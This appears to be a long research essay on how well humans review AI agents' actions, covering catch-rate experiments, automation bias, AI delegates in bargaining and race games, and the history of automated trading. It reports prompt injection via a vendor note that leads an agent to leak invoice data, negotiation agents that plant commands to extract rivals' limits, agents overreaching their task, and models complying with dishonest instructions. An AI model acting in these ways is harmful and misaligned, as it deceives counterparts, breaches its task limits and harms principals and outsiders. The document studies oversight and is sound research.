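Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from an outside test of auto mode on 128 ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because some risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier. The test used an early version and deliberately made it unclear what the user had authorised. Auto mode may therefore be good at recognising obvious danger but poor at judging what its user would have allowed.

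### Catch rates in other experiments

The closest independent comparison is Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

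A second group had help from an AI reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant. The ten included all seven that went too far, but participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven, so escalating the right actions helped little here. A third group set standing rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that approved everything individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome even though the task didn't include it.

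Programmers also miss errors in work they understand. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked on tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

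People are even worse at detecting problems when someone has tampered with the delegate. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and in some scenarios experts were more easily deceived than other people.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest catch rates. In its experiment, 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests on four different screens.

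| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in code | One task in three | 39% |
| Yan, individual approval | An action beyond the task | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A request that broke the user's instructions | One request in two | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

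These experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show why their rates differ. But the rate was lowest in the experiment where bad actions were rarest, and other research gives a reason to expect this.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People who seldom see a target become less likely to report it when it does appear. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms.

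The effect makes review less valuable as delegates improve. Suppose a better delegate halves the expected loss from 8 to 4, and its reviewers, who now see fewer errors, catch 30% of the harm instead of 50%. The loss that review prevents falls from 4 to 1.2, whereas it would fall only to 2 if reviewers still caught 50%. In the earlier game, both principals would keep reviewing before this change, but afterward review would barely be worth its direct cost, even to a principal without a rival.

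Extra reviewers don't necessarily help. If each reviewer catches a share p of the errors independently, a majority of three will catch:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer catches a problem with probability p, a majority vote of three catches it less often than a single reviewer would whenever p is below one half. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the majority would catch only about 5% of problems. If any one of the three could block an action, they would catch about 36%, but there would also be more false alarms. The 36% estimate is optimistic because reviewers who see the same screen tend to miss the same things.

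### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

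Training in AI doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors. According to NEJM Clinician, all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Doctors who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, against 73.3% for those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors. The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, so the drop in accuracy came from their choosing to follow them.

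Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an MIT study in which clinicians were more likely than non-experts to recognise an AI system's wrong diagnoses.

Time pressure may affect the size of reviewers' errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Under time pressure, they still abandoned correct judgements in about 7% of assessments, but their estimates were further from the truth. A firm that hurries its reviewers might therefore suffer larger losses even if they make no more mistakes.

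### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, leaving them less prepared when they have to take over. A reviewer of AI decisions is in a similar position, since the delegate does the routine work and the reviewer handles the unusual cases.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing AI agents wears down the abilities that review requires. In the short term, reviewers tire of approving prompts and stop reading them closely. Over a longer period, they lose the skills needed to judge the work. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the short-term claim. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) reports a study that fits the long-term claim, in which experienced doctors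 who had used AI to look for colon cancer became worse at finding it without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could make the delegate worse. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which discourage careful reading. This mechanism is plausible, but they offer no experiment that follows a whole cycle of review and retraining.

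They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to assess, whereas an agent's user has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment partly supports the objection. Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Two rounds can't show whether the improvement lasts, but review doesn't always get worse with practice if people learn what they missed.

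### When the machine is better than its reviewer

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a delegate that was right. If a delegate is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, but wrongly overturning 2.6% of the correct decisions cancels that gain. If the delegate is right 99% of the time, wrongly overturning 0.5% is enough to cancel the gain. Review may still be worthwhile when a missed error does much more harm than a wrongly overturned decision.

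*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

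One of the experiments shows both patterns. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. For pictures of birds, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 81% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

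In chess, the human contribution disappeared as the machines improved. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use engines, the programs that calculate moves. The amateurs were good at judging which engine to trust in which position. That advantage didn't last, as Gwern notes in his example of advanced chess. Once an engine's move is nearly always better than the one its human partner would choose, the partner does best by never overriding it. A business owner may still do better by stepping in if she has information that her delegate lacks.

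Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The combination did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

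Evidence from medicine is mixed. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. But the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did better than either doctors or AI systems, because doctors and AI made errors different enough to cancel out. A person who makes a separate diagnosis can add information that is lost when they only approve the AI's.

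### Raising the catch rate

Better information helps reviewers most clearly in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a standard prompt gives no sign of trouble. Each of the four screens went to 20 people:

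| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full history as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

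The improvement from the third screen to the fourth could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so people would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests in ordinary work, where they are rarer. Decisions also took twice as long with the last screen as with the shortest prompt. If this raised the cost of review from 1 to 2 in the earlier game, the last screen would be worth using when L was above about 3.2, not counting any business lost to the longer delay.

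In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice of oversight method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. The way a firm arranges review may therefore do more to prevent bad actions than to help people fix them.

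Reviewers might pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic. They may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they catch more errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they relate. This works only for changes that the principal can still undo.

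They also recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, which should reduce automation bias. This takes longer because the reviewer has to repeat part of the agent's work. A quicker option is to give the reviewer a source of information that the delegate lacks. For example, an office manager reviewing an order for 400 boxes of paper can check the stockroom, which is more useful than reading the order twice.

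Breaks and rotation should help with fatigue, but Anthropic's figures suggest the improvement is limited. If a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands and a tired one catches 5%, replacing people before they tire can't raise the rate above 17%. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest choosing reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it, and dropping output targets that reward speed. A firm that is losing orders to a faster rival may find it hard to drop those targets.

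When errors are rare, planting more of them can help reviewers miss fewer. In a field experiment with 290 people who labelled blood cells online, Epping and colleagues mixed in pictures with known answers and told participants whether they had labelled those correctly. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary pictures. When they also made up 20% of the known pictures, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the ordinary ones. When half of the known pictures showed cancerous cells, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Known pictures were a third of the total, so increasing their share of cancerous cells raised the overall share only from 20% to 30%.

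A firm would have to plant errors regularly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, and visible failures didn't improve detection overall. Still, planting errors needn't add much work. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, adding 110 planted harmful actions means that 10% of the actions reviewers see are harmful, and they have 11% more decisions to make. The share of planted errors they catch also gives the firm an estimate of its catch rate.

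## Experiments on delegates that compete and bargain

The experiments on reviewers measured how many bad actions people stop, but in none of them did taking time to review lose anyone a customer. To test whether unreviewed delegates beat reviewed ones, an experimenter would put both kinds into the same contest, run them on the same AI model, and compare what their principals earned after paying for mistakes. No published experiment appears to have done this. The nearest ones either compare the two kinds of delegate without having them compete, or have delegates compete without human review.

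### The nearest comparison

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each of nine turns, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI. An "Advisor" suggested a move that the player could accept, change or ignore, which amounts to an approval step. A "Coach" commented on the player's own idea, and a "Delegate" moved for the player. Players could turn down the help on any turn.

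Only access to the Delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains from trade, yet 44% of players preferred the Advisor and 19% the Delegate. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games, but players with the Advisor or the Coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and made the kind of trades people make unaided. Slow players lost nothing in this game, so the difference came from players changing or ignoring the proposals, not from delay.

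All three players in a group always had the same kind of help, so the experiment can't show who would win a contest if their help differed. Use of the Delegate raised the gains of players who weren't using it by 21.6%, because it proposed trades that suited both sides. The evidence that it helped its own users was only suggestive. Two wholesalers who want the same order have much less room for mutual gain.

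Speed mattered far more in the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Customers' AI agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor, and businesses' AI agents sent them offers. The customers and businesses were invented, so no principal could intervene. All the models tended to accept the first proposal, which gave a quick response 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A wholesaler whose delegate waits an hour for approval would do very badly with customers like these.

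But the customers' delegates were making a mistake by choosing too early, because their principals missed better offers that came later. A customer could instruct a delegate to collect offers for an hour before choosing, which would give the slower wholesaler a chance again. The speed advantage S therefore depends partly on how buyers set up their delegates, which a seller can't control.

### A race for two pounds

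Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the choice between caution and speed without any delegates or reviewers. In the online game that 340 people completed, each player ran a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps.

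Each round also paid a small sum. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average was nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

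chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. For a race of exactly nine rounds, the rules give you these average payoffs:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | You always Unsafe, rival always Safe | You Unsafe once, rival always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 109.2 |
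| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 99.4 |

At the two higher risks, a pair of careful players does much better than a pair of careless ones. But one Unsafe round against a Safe rival is enough to win the whole prize at little risk, so caution is hard to sustain even when the risk is set at 90%. The game resembles a contest for a single patent more than a market in which a slightly slower firm keeps most of its customers.

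After the first round, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for gambles would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

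They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both had just played Safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment also can't show how much competition reduced caution, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people who developed the same technology alone.

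### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven AI models, each of which played against itself. The models varied far more in their averages than the human groups had:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
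| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, a difference that is lost in its average. As the payoffs above show, these choices give the highest payoffs when both players choose alike, but a Safe player can still lose the prize to a rival who plays Unsafe once. Results from a model playing itself are therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a less careful model.

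The instructions mattered as much as the model. When Pham and colleagues changed one description in the prompt from a very cautious executive to a very daring one, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for gambling made almost no difference to how they played. A principal under pressure from a rival could pass that pressure on by changing one sentence of the delegate's instructions.

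The experiments also included larger races using the two OpenAI models. With three, four and five players respectively, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Race theory usually predicts more risk with more competitors, but these figures are a poor test of that prediction. Adding players also changed the payoffs for each round, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

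It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. They didn't report this test for the seven models in the table, which may have done much better.

### Bargaining without supervision

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Entrants could test and revise their instructions beforehand, but couldn't intervene once their delegates began to bargain over a chair, a lease or a job. Every delegate faced every other one, for about 120,000 negotiations in all.

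Friendly delegates reached more agreements but took a smaller share when they agreed. Forceful ones took more but created less total value for the two sides. The best all-round entry, which reached a deal 81% of the time, prepared in detail before each negotiation and had safeguards to keep its plans secret.

The delegates that took the most value put commands in their messages that led rival delegates to reveal their bargaining positions, a trick that would not work on people. A principal whose delegate reveals her limit may pay far too much, and she will probably miss the leak if she approves only the finished deal. Other agents rated the leading version in the bottom 4% as a negotiating partner. This lowered its overall ranking, but it lost no later business because the tournament consisted of single meetings.

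Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unsupervised bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their delegates traded with one another for a week without consulting them, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this. But one delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a purchase that an approval step would almost certainly have prevented.

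Approval would have done less to prevent a second kind of loss, which came from having a weaker delegate. Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a delegate based on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus delegates got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus delegates paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus delegate sold a broken folding bike for $65, while in another market a Haiku delegate sold it to the same buyer for $38.

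The people with weaker delegates didn't notice that they got worse prices. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. If asked to approve the deals, they would presumably have accepted the bad prices. The ratings also weaken the hope that principals will abandon a poor delegate once it costs them money. However, the participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and the company hadn't tried to make the market very competitive.

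*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets, some sellers' agents sold below cost, and some negotiations stalled because neither agent would settle or leave. Payment software can enforce a budget, and a time limit can end a stalled negotiation, so preventing these two problems doesn't require a person to approve each deal.

### Vague orders and dishonest results

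A delegate can also harm outsiders because its principal wants it to. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten rolls of a die and paid one cent per spot reported. Honest reports of the rolls they saw paid 35 cents, and ten sixes paid 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to do it.

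| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People who gave the program rules had to state the lie in order to cheat, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die showed a one. With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the method to the program. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had much the same results. An order to "raise our margins this quarter" resembles the dial more than the rules. An approval step might make principals more honest by showing them each false statement before it went out, but Köbis and colleagues didn't test that.

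Another experiment tested whether delegates would refuse to cheat. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for more of it from machines than from humans. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although they were paid to follow instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In a second game, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time.

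Cheating fell the most when the principal's instructions ended with an explicit ban on false reports. In the die-roll game, all the models except GPT-4 still usually cheated after a general reminder about honesty. In the tax game, the same reminder at the end of the instructions made every model except Llama mostly honest. All four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

An employee who refuses a dishonest order protects outsiders, even if reviewing isn't part of the job. A firm that replaces such employees with obedient AI delegates removes that protection. If the dishonesty was the principal's idea, having her approve every action won't restore it.

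### From short games to markets and wars

The players in these games had little to lose. Full cheating on the die rolls was worth an extra 25 cents, and the race paid £2. Someone who accepts a 90% risk of losing £2 might be much more careful with a company, but a director whose company will fail anyway might be less careful. Higher stakes could therefore change the results in either direction. In the race, a setback also hurt only the winner, whereas a war that starts by mistake harms both sides and many people who had no part in the decision.

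The games also end before most consequences of carelessness would appear. Customers can leave a firm after a bad experience, and a firm that sees its rival in court may bring back its own human reviewers. Armies may not get a second chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), programs that calculated how to gain the most from each trade did well overall, but other players often rejected their offers. Rejected offers could do more harm in a market where people remember who made them.

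Tests with only two negotiators can also mislead. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that an agent trained only in isolated negotiations found far fewer trading partners once rivals competed for scarce demand. A version trained against rivals avoided this problem but failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that there are few tests of how AI agents perform in groups. They suggest that experimenters could give AI agents stakes that resemble real ones, which is hard to do with human subjects. Such experiments would help predict how delegates behave, but they may not predict whether principals keep an approval step, because people make that decision with their own money and careers at risk.

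A simple, direct test would be to repeat Project Deal but require half of the delegates, chosen at random, to wait for their owners' approval before closing a deal. Comparing the two groups' gains, after subtracting the cost of any duplicate purchases, would show whether review left owners better off in that market. A third group, whose owners were ready to answer immediately, would help separate the effect of delay from the effect of the owners' decisions.

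## Financial markets, where trade-by-trade approval ended

Firms in stock and futures markets have competed in something like this contest for decades, with real money but without random assignment. Traders once agreed on prices face to face on exchange floors. Computers now handle nearly all of this trading, and nobody approves individual trades. Most trading programs are far simpler than today's AI delegates, but the firms that adopted them faced the same choice between checking each action and keeping up with competitors.

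### Why a slow quote loses money

A market maker continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose a share is worth $10.01, and she offers to buy 1,000 shares at $10.00 or sell 1,000 at $10.02. She earns $10 when an ordinary customer accepts either price. Then news raises the share's value to $10.05. If somebody buys from her at $10.02 before she changes her quote, she loses $30. Traders call this sniping a stale quote. She loses money overall if more than one trade in four is a snipe.

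If she takes two seconds to approve each new quote, any computer that follows the same news can trade at her old price before she changes it. She could protect herself by quoting $9.97 and $10.05, but her customers would go to someone with better prices.

A fast computer doesn't fully solve the problem. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the way exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose five equally fast firms see the news at once, and one of them still has a quote in the market at the old price. It tries to cancel the quote while the other four try to trade against it, so its message arrives first only one time in five. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay for a slightly faster connection. High-frequency trading firms compete in this way, using very fast computers to make many trades and holding each position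 only briefly.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using London Stock Exchange messages, including failed attempts, which show who lost. Each FTSE 100 stock had about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A two-second approval takes at least 200,000 times as long. The average race was worth about half the smallest permitted price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

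### How quickly people stopped quoting

People traded the stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange mainly by hand, on its floor, until October 2006. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, recorded what followed. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), these figures changed within five years:

| Trading in NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
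|---|---|---|
| Average time for the NYSE to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| The NYSE's own share of the trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

As trades became smaller and more numerous, each one became less worth a person's attention.

The law, as well as competition, pushed American markets toward automation. Under the older rules, brokers often had to wait for a slow exchange to respond when it displayed the best price, which sheltered human traders from faster rivals. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, protected only "automated" quotes. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) repeats the original test, under which a quote doesn't qualify if a person can decide what happens to an order after it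 arrives. The SEC had compared a one-second response from automated markets with 15 seconds from manual ones. It later called the rule an important impetus for the NYSE's change, so the American figures don't measure how fast competition alone would have ended human quoting.

In an earlier European case, too, speed wasn't the only pressure. At the start of 1997, the London exchange LIFFE handled about 65% of trading in Bund futures, which are contracts on German government bonds. Its traders shouted their bids across a floor, while its German rival Eurex used screens. Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, found that all of the trading moved to Eurex within 21 months. The gap between buying and selling prices was similar on both exchanges for most of that time, but Eurex cut its fees, and electronic trading needed only about a third as much spending on labour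 and equipment. A difference of roughly 3% in total costs was enough to move the market because traders want to be where other traders are. In terms of the earlier game, the shift was mostly due to the review cost c and less to the speed advantage S.

Floor trading lasted longer where contracts were complicated. In spring 1998, The Independent reported that LIFFE still dominated short-term interest-rate products, and an exchange spokesperson credited its human traders. Even so, LIFFE closed its last trading floor in 2000.

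### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reprints the core of the joint report on this crash by the US stock and futures regulators. At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time had passed. The group had chosen the sale and the program, but the program sent the orders without further approval.

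High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 while cutting their own holdings by only about 2,000. The extra volume made the program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 because traders are passing the same contracts around, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived.

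By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen below 1% of their morning level. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied and began to recover. The program kept selling as prices rose, until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

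Individual shares did worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some market makers had left "stub quotes" in place, which SIFMA's *Flash Crash Anniversary* (2020) describes as placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The SEC banned stub quotes in November 2010.

The same fund group had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours in that earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that human involvement slowed the selling, but a program with a price limit might have slowed it too, and the market was under more stress on 6 May.

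Researchers still dispute how much the sale contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data company Nanex believes the seller never sent orders designed to execute at once, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Together with the other short-term intermediaries, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The fund's program did what its user had set it to do, so checking whether it followed instructions would have revealed no problem.

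### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of US stock trading. Its failure began with an ordinary mistake, described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

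Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter used to determine when to stop, but didn't retest the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending small orders for shares that Knight had already traded. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

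Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Its systems sent them 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody treated these as warnings. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen gave no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While looking for the cause, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which set off the old function there as well.

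The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate these positions grew, an automatic limit of $2 million would have taken effect in less than a second, and one of $100 million in about 41 seconds.

The SEC also concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. That review would have taken a few minutes and delayed no customer's order. Here S was close to zero and the possible loss was enormous, so human review was well worth doing even in one of the world's fastest businesses.

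Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Its trading loss was 38 times the penalty, and the firm merged with a competitor the year after the loss. This supports the view that careless firms suffer for their mistakes, but an earlier loss had led Knight to fix little more than the fault that caused it. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data.

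### What replaced approval

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Before an order goes to an exchange, the broker's software must check it against preset credit and capital limits, and reject it if its price or size looks wrong or it appears to be a duplicate. For example, if a customer with a $5 million limit has already used $4.7 million, the software blocks a further order for $400,000. Software reviews every order, while people set the limits and examine the system at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the system complies with the rule.

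The rule is a coordinated floor like the one in the earlier game, except that machines do the required review. It depends on firms to apply it properly. Knight had assessed itself as compliant without considering whether its order-sending system could malfunction.

The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, add requirements for the programs themselves. Firms must test a trading algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it under cautious limits. They must also have a kill switch that immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders. Another safeguard disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a designated employee turns it back on. That rule keeps an approval step, but it delays trading only after a program has behaved unusually.

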